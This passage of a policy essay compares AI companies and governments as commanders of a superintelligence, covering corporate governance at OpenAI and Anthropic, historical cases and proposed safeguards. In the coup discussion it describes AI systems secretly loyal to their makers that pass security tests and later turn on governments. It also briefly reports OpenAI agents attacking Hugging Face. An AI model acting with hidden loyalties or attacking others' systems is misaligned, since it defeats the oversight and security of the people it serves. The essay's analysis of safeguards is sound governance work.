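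Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, but that Anthropic has tried to show that a company can build carefully and still succeed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) gives an example of how his "race to the top" spreads. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic's choice of customers may also help. It sells largely to businesses, which want reliable work, and in February 2026 it said it would keep advertising out of Claude, so it has less reason than a social network to keep people hooked.

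Commercial incentives can encourage the kinds of safety that recruits and customers notice. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't invent figures. It has much less reason to pay for protection against foreign spies who might steal the model, or for slower research, because most of the harm from theft or hasty research would fall on other people. Amodei also admits that being in the lead, where his strategy works best, speeds up the whole field.

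The sacrifices so far have been real but manageable. Companies have accepted delays of weeks or months, and Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars by cutting off Chinese-owned firms while its revenue grew about fourteenfold. OpenAI and Anthropic dropped promises that were more open-ended, such as a permanent limit on what investors could earn and a pause that might have lasted for years. It is reasonable to expect a safety-focused company to wait a while when its leaders are frightened, but not to rely on it to wait indefinitely while a rival passes it.

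### When the company no longer needs customers

Most of the commercial pressure on the company would end if it gained a decisive advantage. No competitor could threaten it, and with a superintelligence that could run factories and laboratories, it would no longer depend on lenders. Investors could still sell their shares in protest, but this would not constrain the company. The objection that the company must earn money is therefore strongest before it gains this advantage and may fail entirely afterwards.

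The race would still have helped decide which company built superintelligence first, and that might not have been a firm that had taken every precaution. For a time, the company would also have to keep its suppliers happy, because even with an extraordinary system it would still be buying its chips from Taiwan and its electricity from the local grid.

The company's shares would still exist. If the superintelligence designed a cure for Alzheimer's disease, the directors would have to decide whether to give it away or charge whatever families could pay. They might own billions of dollars of stock, and so might their oldest friends. They wouldn't need more money but, like many rich people, they might still want it.

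### The East India Company in Bengal

The East India Company is a famous case of a company that gained so much power that it no longer depended on its customers. Queen Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600, and for a century and a half it bought Indian goods largely with silver shipped from Britain. In 1757 its army defeated the ruler of Bengal. In 1765 the Mughal emperor, whom it had also defeated, granted it the right to collect taxes from the tens of millions of people in Bengal and the neighbouring provinces. It could then buy Bengal's cloth with this tax revenue instead of silver from Britain.

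The company did not become more generous when its need for money eased, which suggests that this need had not been the problem. Its shareholders voted to raise the dividend from 6% to 10% in 1766, and to 12.5% the year after. Its employees in Bengal traded on their own account, often using the company's power against local merchants, and went home rich.

The rains failed in 1769, and famine followed in 1770. The company provided little relief and kept collecting taxes. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, reported to London that the company had collected more in 1771 than in 1768, although he estimated that a third of the people had died. That would be about ten million, but some recent historians think the number was between one and two million.

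In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith argued that the East India Company's interests as ruler of Bengal conflicted with its interests as a merchant. As ruler, it should want Bengalis to sell their goods at high prices and buy European goods cheaply, because a richer country pays more tax. As a merchant, it wanted to buy from Bengalis cheaply and sell to them at high prices. Smith thought the merchant's habits usually won, and called rule by such a company "perhaps, the worst of all governments". He also suspected that the company's restrictions on the rice trade had helped turn a shortage into a famine. Smith said he was criticising the situation the company's men were in, not their characters, since others in their place would have behaved no better. The same objection applies to trusting an AI company because of the people who run it.

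Parliament was slow to step in, and it began by asking for a share of the money. From 1767 the East India Company had to pay the British government £400,000 a year, which gave ministers their own interest in Bengal's taxes. The company nearly went bankrupt in 1772, and the next year Parliament lent it £1.4 million and imposed a governor-general and a court. In 1784 Parliament put a board of ministers over the company's government of India, and in 1813 it ended the company's monopoly of Indian trade. In 1833 it made the company stop trading altogether. For its last 25 years in power the company had no customers, and its shareholders drew a fixed dividend of 10.5% from Indian taxes. The Crown took over in 1858, after a huge rebellion.

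Famines continued in India after the Crown replaced the company. More than five million people died in the one that began in 1876, while merchants kept exporting grain and the viceroy resisted interfering with the market. Two to three million died in Bengal in 1943. Britain was a parliamentary state, but Indians couldn't vote its government out. The economist Amartya Sen, who saw the 1943 famine as a child, observed that no functioning democracy with a free press has ever had a major famine. If he is right, it mattered less whether India's rulers were merchants or officials than whether hungry people could threaten their jobs.

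Unlike a safety-focused company, the East India Company never claimed to exist for the good of humanity, and its directors had no legal duty to consider it. It also got rich by taking from farmers, so a larger dividend left them with less. A superintelligence could create new wealth without taking from anyone, so generosity would cost the company that controlled it far less.

Smith thought that a ruler's interest normally matches the country's because the ruler lives on its taxes. But anyone who commanded machines that produced everything, including a president, would not need anybody's taxes and would lose that selfish reason to keep people prosperous.

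### What tempts a government

Governments don't have to please shareholders, but their leaders have political incentives. In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned that the Soviet Union was ahead of the United States in long-range missiles, when in fact the United States was well ahead. President Eisenhower had good reason to doubt this "missile gap", but much of his evidence came from secret reconnaissance, which he wouldn't reveal to win an argument. Kennedy won the election and his officials soon learned the truth, but the government still went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The election and the rivalry with the Soviet Union had made a false belief useful, and secrecy had made it harder to correct. A president commanding a superintelligence could face the same pressures, with only a few weeks to decide and an opponent calling him weak.

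Secrecy also lets officials hide their mistakes. In the 1950s the US Atomic Energy Commission assured people living downwind of its Nevada test site that they were in no danger. Congress apologised to them in 1990 and offered compensation. The commission had a conflict of interest because it was supposed to both promote and regulate nuclear power, and Congress didn't separate the two jobs until 1974.

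Heads of state can have a financial interest too. King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo from 1885 to 1908 almost as private property. His agents took hostages to force people to gather rubber and killed those who refused, and historians think the population may have fallen by millions. In Belgium, Leopold was a constitutional monarch, and a parliament restrained him. Nationalizing an AI company would not necessarily remove the commercial motive either. A government that owned half of OpenAI, as Senator Sanders has proposed, might come to depend on its profits, as British ministers came to depend on revenue from Bengal.

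The temptation to stay in office may outlast the temptation to profit. A superintelligence could make money nearly worthless to whoever controlled it, but it would make staying in control more valuable than ever. That gives a president a reason to cheat in the next election, and a chief executive the same reason to get rid of any director who might vote to replace him.

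## The objection that nothing outside the company could check it

The objection is that a company that commanded a superintelligence would have no external check, meaning no person or body outside the company could stop or correct it against its will. By contrast, voters who dislike a law can elect people to repeal it, and a judge can order a firm to stop selling a dangerous product. Even a wise and generous company would make mistakes, which do more harm when nobody can reverse them, and different people would eventually run it.

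This objection favours a state only if somebody could correct the state. That is uncertain, because presidents and prime ministers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and an obedient superintelligence would remove that need.

### What restrains each of them today

These are the main restraints on a large AI company:

| Restraint | Why it works today | If the company needs nobody's cooperation |
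|---|---|---|
| Competitors | Customers can buy elsewhere | Gone, if the company has a decisive advantage |
| Customers | The company needs revenue | Gone |
| Staff | Engineers can object, leak or resign | Mostly gone |
| Regulators | Fines hurt, and inspectors can get in | Works only if the state can still use force |
| Courts | Banks, suppliers and police act on rulings | Works only if the state can still use force |
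| The home state's force | Police and soldiers can take the buildings | Works until the company can resist them |

A government faces a different set:

| Restraint | Why it works today | If the leader needs nobody's cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | Officials and soldiers obey the winner | Works only if the superintelligence obeys the winner too |
| Courts | Officials carry out rulings | Works only if the leader chooses to comply |
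| Legislatures | The government needs money and lawful authority | Weak, if machines supply the money and ignore the law |
| Officials who refuse orders | The leader can't replace them all at once | Gone |
| Other states | They can retaliate or withhold trade | Works until the state has a decisive advantage |

Courts and legislatures are less independent of a leader's staff than they look, because they have no staff of their own who could force a president to do anything. Alexander Hamilton wrote in 1788 that the judiciary has "neither force nor will, but merely judgment", so it depends on others to carry out its rulings.

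On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Lawmakers climbed the fences to get in, and 190 of them voted unanimously to end it. Yoon gave way about six hours after declaring it. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, it credited the vote partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. The legislature and the court were the formal checks on Yoon, but the lawmakers could vote only because the soldiers and police didn't try very hard to keep them out. Machines built to obey him would have carried out his orders in full.

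A court order against a company would lose its force in the same way. If a judge told an AI company today to shut down its best model, its engineers would probably refuse to break the law, its bank would freeze its accounts if the judge asked, and police would eventually arrive at the data centre. If the company no longer needed engineers or a bank, only the police could enforce the order, and they would fail if its AI system could defeat them.

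The remaining check is force from outside. Other governments can threaten both states and companies, but a company's own government can threaten it too. So a company starts with one more external check than a state does, and that check is probably the most effective of all those on either one.

### Who has the final say if the check works

The home state's power over the company creates a dilemma for anyone who wants the company in command:

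1. Either the state could overrule the company about what the superintelligence does, or it couldn't.
2. If it could, the state has the final say, and the company runs the system with the state's permission.
3. If it couldn't, the company has escaped the one outside body that was strong enough to correct it.
4. So the company can't both command the superintelligence and remain under an effective external check.

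Forethought argues that a company is the least likely project to rule the world, because its government could seize it. That should reassure people who fear such an outcome, but it is a problem for people who want the company in charge, because the company would probably lose that position at about the time it began to matter. Forethought expects the government to intervene anyway, and to end up with its own project, set up in haste and without other countries.

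A supporter could argue more modestly that, because a government project has no government above it, it may be safer for a company to build superintelligence while a stronger state watches. This is a decent argument for letting companies build and operate superintelligence, but it doesn't support putting a company in command, because it relies on the state keeping the final say.

The dilemma has a gap, because overruling somebody can mean stopping them or telling them what to do instead, and a state might be able to do one without the other. Suppose important orders and changes to the system's standing instructions take effect only if both the company's board and a public body approve them. Each would then check the other, and neither would have the final say. Bostrom's investment model is a little like this, since the company and its host government each hold a veto.

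Under divided control, an order to stop every rival project would need approval from both the public body and the company. The public body might refuse because it expects a nuclear-armed government to retaliate, and the company might refuse because the targets include university departments. Many bad orders would fail this way, so divided control deserves serious consideration, though it also has some awkward problems.

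A veto can turn into command through threats. Officials who can shut the system down can tell the company to approve their order or lose everything, and a company whose system runs the country's air defences can make the same sort of threat in return. Whichever side could better survive a shutdown would usually get its way. The company and the officials might also simply agree with each other, in which case the two vetoes protect nobody else. (In Gavin Baker's disputed story about Anthropic, the company and Washington were going to decide together who got powerful AI.)

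Emergencies are another problem, because when two veto-holders disagree, nothing happens. Most people would want that if the order were to attack somebody, but not if a foreign system were already attacking. This would create strong pressure to let one side act alone in an emergency, and whoever had the power to declare one would be close to having sole command.

The locks would also have to cover every copy of the system. A company with one unlocked copy in a secret laboratory would keep final control, whatever the terms of the agreement. So divided control could work only if engineers built it in before the system became powerful, and if each side could keep checking that the other had not found a way around it. Even then, the company would be sharing control with a public body, which is not the arrangement its supporters set out to defend.

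### A chain of command with a record

Aschenbrenner makes the conservative case for the state in *Situational Awareness*. He asks readers to imagine Elon Musk, or some nonprofit's board, in final command of the nuclear arsenal. He points out that the American military could already seize power or kill nearly every civilian in the country. Americans rely on a constitution, courts, and norms such as generals refusing illegal orders to prevent this, rather than letting many companies have nuclear arsenals. Those safeguards have lasted for hundreds of years. The special governance structures at AI labs, he writes, "collapsed the first time they were tested".

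He calls this a Burkean argument, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who distrusted clever replacements for old institutions. (Burke also led the effort to convict Warren Hastings of misrule in India. The trial took seven years, and the Lords acquitted Hastings, which says something about how well old institutions corrected a powerful company.)

A long record is good evidence only if conditions stay roughly the same. American institutions built their record while presidents needed soldiers, clerks and taxpayers. Aschenbrenner observes that the head of an AI company could stage a coup without help from employees, because AI would already be doing most of their work. But his argument relies on generals refusing illegal orders, and if machines also do the fighting, a general's refusal matters no more than an engineer's resignation.

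He doesn't claim to have solved this. He complains that hardly anyone has worked out the checks and balances for a government AI project, and suggests that the Senate should confirm its key officials and that Congress should be kept informed, which it wasn't during the Manhattan Project. Both are good ideas, but they would be effective mainly early on, when a president who ignored the Senate would still find people unwilling to help.

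He also admits that his plan would give private companies a role that is unprecedented by the standards of weapons of mass destruction. American companies may make components for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one, whereas his plan would make AI labs partners in the government project.

Forethought objects that nobody designed or tested corporate governance for political power, which is a separate reason to expect companies to do worse than states. The American constitution was at least written to restrain a president who would command an army. The usual tools of corporate governance are shareholders' rights to elect, remove and sue directors, as Anthropic explained when it announced its own governing trust in 2023. These rights protect a business from people who might neglect it or steal from it. A shareholder who wins a lawsuit needs a court to enforce the judgment, and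 a director whom shareholders vote out leaves because banks, staff and police will stop treating him as a director. Shareholders would therefore lose control of the company if the courts did.

This seems like a good reason to prefer institutions built for the job, but it doesn't show that they would still work. Forethought makes the milder claim that democratic government is the best approach to political power anyone has tried, and offers this as one consideration that others could outweigh.

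### Coups that need no soldiers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined heads of state and company leaders together in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that advanced AI could let a tiny group, or even one person, seize power without the supporters this has always required, even in an established democracy.

A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to him. He might not have to hide much, because armies are supposed to obey their commander-in-chief, and each replacement could look like a sensible way to save money or lives. The leader of an AI project would more likely build AI systems that are secretly loyal to him. For example, the company might sell the army robots that pass every security test and later turn on the government. The loyalty could also spread unnoticed if AI systems that have it help design the next ones.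 Senior people in either the government or the company could also keep the most capable system to themselves, using it to plan, persuade, hack and develop weapons until nobody could stop them.

Their comparison is less one-sided than Aschenbrenner's. A president already has an army and the legal right to command it, so taking over the country would require less of him than of a chief executive. The chief executive's advantage is that his staff build the systems, so he can hide things in them that a buyer may never find. An obedient superintelligence makes both routes easier. It would not refuse to help with a coup, and it would conceal its loyalty well if its commander told it to.

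The paper recommends that developers write and enforce rules against helping with a coup, let auditors search for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several independent parties. It also recommends that governments decide in advance what they may use advanced AI for, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. The advice about suppliers is sound while their systems are similarly capable. An army with drones from three companies can use two makes against the third, but this doesn't help if the third company is far ahead.

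Forethought would rather rely on allies. If several democracies ran one project and one of them turned authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Each country's share of the votes would be fixed from the start so that no country could gain power by adding to its population, perhaps with digital citizens. The allies would in effect take over the role of a general who refuses an order. This would work only if the superintelligence could not act without the allies' consent, since an ally with only a vote could be outvoted or ignored.

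### OpenAI's board in November 2023

Supporters of the company can reply that it would have internal checks, meaning bodies that can overrule or remove its leaders. The best-known attempt to use one lasted less than a week. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to a nonprofit, had no duty to investors, and had the legal power to fire him.

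Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many of them expected to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Investors also pressed for Altman's return. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he was back four days after his dismissal and that most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review later attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products.

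So the board was not trying to stop a dangerous launch, and it may have handled the firing badly. The case is still evidence about whether such a board can remove a popular chief executive. OpenAI needed its staff and Microsoft's money, and because the staff and Microsoft both sided with Altman, the directors' legal rights gave them little power. Employees, whom people usually think of as a restraint on their bosses, instead restrained the board and helped Altman get his job back.

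How an obedient superintelligence would change this depends on whom it obeys. If the system had taken orders from the board, a walkout would hardly have mattered, and the directors could have dismissed Altman and carried on. If it had taken orders from him as chief executive, he could have ignored the dismissal. An internal check is therefore only as reliable as the system's standing instructions about whose orders to follow, and whoever commands the system can rewrite those instructions.

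OpenAI has rebuilt its governance since then. The nonprofit, now called a foundation, still chooses the directors of the business. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. But Altman or a designated substitute normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Partly for this reason, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board.

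The committee is in a stronger position than the board of 2023 because OpenAI promised a state government that the committee would have its powers, and the state has courts and police to enforce that promise. The promise could also change. A legal scholar told Fortune (2026) that he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement if the company's structure got in the way of a stock market listing.

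### Who can overrule Anthropic's founders

Anthropic's main internal check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Amodei cites when he says that he can lose his job. The trust has five seats, and trustees may not have a financial stake in the company. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees in 2023, and trustees now elect their own successors for one-year terms. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who all advised Anthropic on the design, present the trust as an answer to the question of whether corporate governance can evolve to make AI safe.

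The Trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove four of the board's seven members. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. So if the trustees thought a new model was too dangerous, they could not block the release themselves. They would have to persuade the directors or replace them with people who agreed.

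It therefore matters a good deal who the trustees are. In October 2026 they were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, with the fifth seat empty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of the original trustees, joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026. Both companies are evidently choosing their overseers from a fairly small circle of people.

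The Trust's majority on the board has been fragile so far. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, had given the Trust's appointees a majority. A month later, another Trust appointee, Jay Kreps, resigned. In October, loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the Trust had still not replaced him. That left three directors on each side, and under the rules at the time the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The Trust is meant to restrain the company's leaders, but it had left them with the deciding vote for months, apparently without anyone intending it.

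When Anthropic went public, it also gave its seven co-founders a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. Anthropic calls the whole structure "novel" in its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that issuing more stock can't dilute the founders' share, and that it lapses once fewer than three of them have remained in the group for 90 days. If most of the founders can't agree how to vote, their votes follow those of the public shareholders, which is the only case where the public's votes are likely to decide anything.

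Once the founders' share is gone, the board will divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, notes that companies once favoured this arrangement as a defence against hostile takeovers. Staggered terms would make it harder for a bad actor to capture Anthropic, but they would also make it slower for anyone to correct the company.

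Others can change the Trust without its agreement. In 2023 Anthropic described "failsafe" provisions that would let a large enough supermajority of stockholders alter the Trust's powers against the trustees' wishes. The required majority would rise as the Trust's power grew. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. Outsiders had difficulty working out the details before the listing because, as loops complained, neither the trust agreement nor a related voting agreement was public.

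Anthropic's reason for the failsafe is that the Trust is an experiment and that people rarely get such things right the first time. This is a good reason, because trustees can be foolish, and if nobody could remove them, they would be the unchecked power that the Trust is supposed to prevent. But those who can overrule the Trust are mostly the people it is there to restrain, or their fellow shareholders. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for such a job was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also couldn't find anything in the prospectus that required management to defer to the board about releasing a powerful but dangerous model.

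The Trust still has some value because it gives some power to people who won't get richer if Anthropic hurries, which few other companies do. But if the Trust and the founders disagreed about a superintelligence, nobody outside the company would have a vote, and the founders would have much more direct access to the machines than the trustees.

### Lawsuits and subpoenas

Federal and state authorities both acted as outside checks on AI companies in 2026. That summer the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into possible violations by Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed both companies and was reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could be expensive and could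 force it to change how it designs its models. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported.

After OpenAI's agents did something harmful, a government that OpenAI doesn't control took the company to court. No internal committee can do that, and a company with a decisive advantage would not face this kind of correction. The state that can overrule a company also need not be one person. California and the FTC are separate from each other, and federal judges can rule against both, so a company that thinks one agency has treated it unfairly can appeal to another authority. Anthropic did this over the supply-chain-risk designation, with mixed results.

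These checks are slow, though. California's suit came four months after the break-in, which is quick for a government. If a system's capability doubled every month, it would be about sixteen times as capable by the time the state sued, before any trial. Lawsuits also mostly deal with harm that has already happened, which is tolerable when the harm is stolen code and the victim, Hugging Face, survives it.

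Governments can misuse these powers too. An agency that can demand a company's records and force it to redesign its models could use those powers to protect the public or to punish the company because its leaders have annoyed the president, and a subpoena would look much the same in either case. That risk is a reason to want courts that can restrain the agency, but it hardly justifies putting the company out of the agency's reach.

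### Cotra's two rules

If courts are too slow, checks might be built into the AI systems themselves, or into the terms on which companies may use them. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, proposes one rule of each kind. She writes that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. If one company gets far enough ahead during an intelligence explosion, no other AI will be good enough to provide that protection, and everyone might have to rely on Claude to protect them from Claude. The company could sell the police and the army systems that are secretly loyal to it, or sell nothing and use its best system to develop weapons.

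Keeping several companies level would help, but Cotra sees two difficulties. A tighter race leaves each company less time for safety work, and it would be hard to arrange so exact a balance anyway. She is more interested in these rules:

- A company must offer for sale to anyone every model that it uses internally.
- A company must train its models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that make it hard for the chief executive or anyone else to secretly train them otherwise.

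The sales rule is meant to stop a company from building up a private lead. It would need a way to find out which models the company is running, and a limit on price so that the company can't charge more than anybody can pay. It would also need a limit on computing power, because a customer with the same model but a hundredth of the chips can do much less with it. Without that limit, a company could sell a few copies while running a million of its own.

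The rule also conflicts with some of the most careful things companies have done, such as Anthropic's decisions to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from the public and to pause general releases in November. Both times, Anthropic's researchers could keep using its best models. Under Cotra's rule, Anthropic would have had to sell those models or stop using them. Stopping might be good, since a company that thinks a model is too dangerous to sell perhaps shouldn't use it to build the next one. But a company in a race would be tempted to sell the model instead.

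The sales rule alone also can't do much if the superintelligence is obedient. Every copy a customer buys would come with standing instructions from the company that trained it. If those instructions put the company's orders above the customer's, selling a million copies would spread the company's power without dividing it. Buyers would therefore need either the power to change the instructions or some assurance about what they contained.

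The law rule, under which AI systems refuse unlawful orders, is the more important of the two. Soldiers and clerks can refuse such orders, and the rule would restore some of that protection when machines replace them, because the system would do roughly what a conscientious officer does. If governments also had to use such systems, the systems would refuse a president's unlawful orders as readily as a chief executive's.

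The rule has to specify whose law the system obeys, since Chinese and American law would require very different things of it. Somebody also has to decide unclear cases faster than courts do. Laws also permit a lot, and a model that merely obeyed them would have helped the Omegas in Tegmark's story, who could do most of what they do legally. It would also have helped a government that legally bought the bulk data Amodei worried about.

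If the system puts the law first, command also passes from the company to the people who make and interpret the law. That would suit anyone who wants legislatures and courts to have the final say, but not someone who wants the company to have it. It would also give little protection in a country where one person controls the legislature and the courts.

Cotra says that both rules would need a third party to verify that companies comply. METR already does some of this work at Anthropic, but by invitation, which the company can withdraw. A verifier would need a government's backing to insist on access. One of Cotra's readers, who posts as Linch, thought it much more likely that governments would partly or fully nationalise AI companies and that the executive branch would gain a great deal of control over what the models are trained to do. The verifier would then have to inspect the president's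 system, and would need someone other than the president to grant it access.

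## Comparing real companies with real states

People who argue about who should command a superintelligence often credit the side they favour with safeguards that don't exist yet and judge the other side by its record. An inspector with full access to a president's AI systems would be a good safeguard, as would a company board that could reliably overrule its founders, but neither exists yet. A supporter of the company may compare Tegmark's fictional Omegas with the US government of 2026, while a supporter of the state may compare a government checked by alert voters and fearless judges with OpenAI in the week its board fired Altman.

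In 1969, the economist Harold Demsetz criticized fellow economist Kenneth Arrow's argument that free markets spend too little on research, according to Econlib's *Harold Demsetz*. Demsetz replied that a gap between a real market and a perfect one doesn't show that a real government would do better. He called Arrow's method the "nirvana approach" and recommended comparing real institutions with one another. Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) explains that this matters in practice because self-interested legislators make real policies and self-interested regulators carry them out.

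Demsetz thought the nirvana approach led people into three fallacies, all of which appear in arguments about AI. The first is to think the grass is always greener elsewhere. OpenAI's staff let a dangerous test continue in June 2026, but that doesn't show that a government laboratory would have stopped it. The second is to expect a free lunch, for example by assuming that a company could spend six months checking a system without losing ground to its rivals. The third is to suppose that people could be different, for example by designing a government project for a president who doesn't mind losing elections.

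As Demsetz allowed, ideals are still useful standards. It is fair to ask how far a company falls short of perfect restraint or accountability, provided the state is held to the same standards.

### What a fair comparison has to include

A policy of leaving command of a superintelligence with its builder would give command to whichever company finished first, though people who favour the policy usually have a particular company in mind. If precautions slow a company down, as they do in the race model, a careful company is less likely to finish first than an equally able careless one. Giving command to the state carries a similar uncertainty, since nobody can guarantee that the winning company's home country will be a democracy.

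Leaders and owners also change. Permanent control of superintelligence would outlast everyone who now runs an AI company, so anyone who trusts Amodei would also have to trust his successors and the company's future owners. Hassabis has already stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. Governments usually change leaders faster. The United States had ten changes of president between 1953 and 2001, and the change in 2025 disrupted an AIDS programme that had saved millions of lives.

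Finally, companies and states can both decay while keeping their names and most of their formal rules. OpenAI dropped its profit cap after six years. In Germany in 1933, a law let Hitler govern without parliament less than two months after he became chancellor. Democracy returned to West Germany only after other countries had defeated the Nazi regime. If superintelligence gave a decayed state a decisive advantage, other countries could not defeat it.

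### An example with invented figures

A small calculation with invented figures shows how much these three considerations matter. Suppose we score a commander from 0 to 1 on how well the world fares under it. A good company, meaning one that keeps its safety mission, scores 0.8, and an ordinary company scores 0.4. A sound state scores 0.5, and a decayed one scores 0.2.

With only the good company and the sound state in view, the company wins easily. But suppose there is just a one-in-three chance that the good company finishes first. The expected score for companies is then

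1/3 × 0.8 + 2/3 × 0.4 = 0.53

which is barely better than the state's 0.5. (At one in four, they would tie.)

Next, suppose that each time a good company changes leaders, there is a 10% chance that it loses its mission for good and becomes ordinary. The chance that the mission survives ten successions is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.35. Since the good company had only a one-in-three chance of winning, the chance that a good company is in command after ten successions is about 0.12, and the expected score is

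0.12 × 0.8 + 0.88 × 0.4 = 0.45

Now the state is ahead, but only because it has stayed sound all this time while the company aged. If the state has a 5% chance of decaying at each of its own ten successions, it has about a 60% chance of still being sound at the end:

0.60 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.38

| What the comparison includes | Company | State | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good company and a sound state | 0.80 | 0.50 | Company |
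| A one-in-three chance that the good company wins | 0.53 | 0.50 | Company |
| Ten successions at the company | 0.45 | 0.50 | State |
| Ten successions at the state as well | 0.45 | 0.38 | Company |

Small changes to the example reverse the result again, so it doesn't show that the company is better. If the state's chance of decay is 1% per succession instead of 5%, the state ends at 0.47, ahead of the company. At 2%, the two are nearly tied. The example also favors companies by assuming that an ordinary company never falls below 0.4. If any company also had a 5% chance at each succession of falling under one person's unchecked rule, which scores 0.2 like a decayed state, companies would end at 0.35, behind the state's 0.38. On the other hand, the example favors the state by assuming that it starts out sound.

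So the ranking depends on rates that nobody has measured. Historians can count the democracies that collapsed, but none of them had a ruler with an obedient superintelligence. No company has ever held this kind of power, so there are no comparable cases to count. Anyone confident that one side would do better is implicitly confident about these rates to within a few percentage points.

### One Western project or several

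Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who also worked on *AI-Enabled Coups*, compare real alternatives on a related question in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They ask whether the United States should centralize AGI development by merging its projects or by shutting down all but the leading one. Either step would need a lot of government involvement and might amount to nationalization.

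Centralizing American AI development in a single project would reduce racing among American companies, though perhaps not by much, since regulation could also slow that race and teams inside the project might still compete. Rivalry also gives companies some reason to scrutinize each other's systems and publish safety research. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling America's chips could lengthen America's lead and give it time to pause later. But China might centralize in response, or blockade Taiwan, and politicians who had sold the project to voters as the way to beat China would find it politically difficult to stop at the crucial moment.

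The effect of centralizing on security is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help, but would also be a more tempting target, so serious attacks might come earlier. Davidson and Hadshar think centralizing is more likely to keep the model weights from less capable attackers than from China, which would have the skill and a stronger motive to steal them.

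Davidson and Hadshar are most confident that centralizing Western AI development in one project would concentrate power. No other Western project would have the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. People outside the project would probably get worse AI, because it would have no competitors trying to sell them something better. The project would also be closer to the government, since there is only one president to deal with. A well-designed project could let many companies adapt and sell its models, and the law could bar it from lobbying or buying media companies. But Davidson and Hadshar argue that such limits would be easier to abandon because they would be set by policy, and the project wouldn't need them to survive competition. They also ask what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring the limits.

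Their best guess, held loosely, is that centralizing would be bad on balance because of this concentration of power. They are more confident that nobody should be very sure centralizing would be good. They also think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

Their critics mainly object that more projects mean more chances of disaster. One commenter compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains some catastrophic balls. If each project had an independent 5% chance of disaster, one project would carry a 5% risk and five would carry about 23%. Davidson replied that one good project might also save the rest, for example by finding a way to make AI safe and sharing it. He thought this effect was more likely to dominate for the next few years, but that the balance could reverse once AI could design world-ending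 weapons.

If we assume that superintelligence is obedient, the gamble is on its commander rather than on the machine. Each extra project adds someone who might give a terrible order, but also someone who might resist one. Having several commanders is therefore safer only if defence is about as easy as attack, which the commenter doubts. A single project means fewer gambles, but nobody is left to resist if its commander gives a terrible order.

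Another objection is that thieves need to break into only the weakest laboratory. In the commenter's hypothetical example, a hacker has a 50% chance of breaking into a single central project. With three projects, each might face a less determined attack that has a 33% chance of success, but the chance that at least one is breached is about 70%. Davidson and Hadshar's side replied that security only has to be good enough, and that the government could probably protect between two and five projects strongly.

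Some objections count against centralizing instead. Commenting on a forum copy of *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Xavier O'Rourke argued that research speed depends on thousands of small decisions about matters such as hiring and debugging, so a lone project would probably be worse run than the best of several competitors. Hadshar tentatively agreed that centralizing would slow progress, though she thought a large enough supply of chips might change her mind. Another reader gave up weighing the benefits of a government project after considering whom President Trump would appoint to run it. Demsetz wanted people to ask this sort of question, but for a permanent command they would also have to ask it about every later president.

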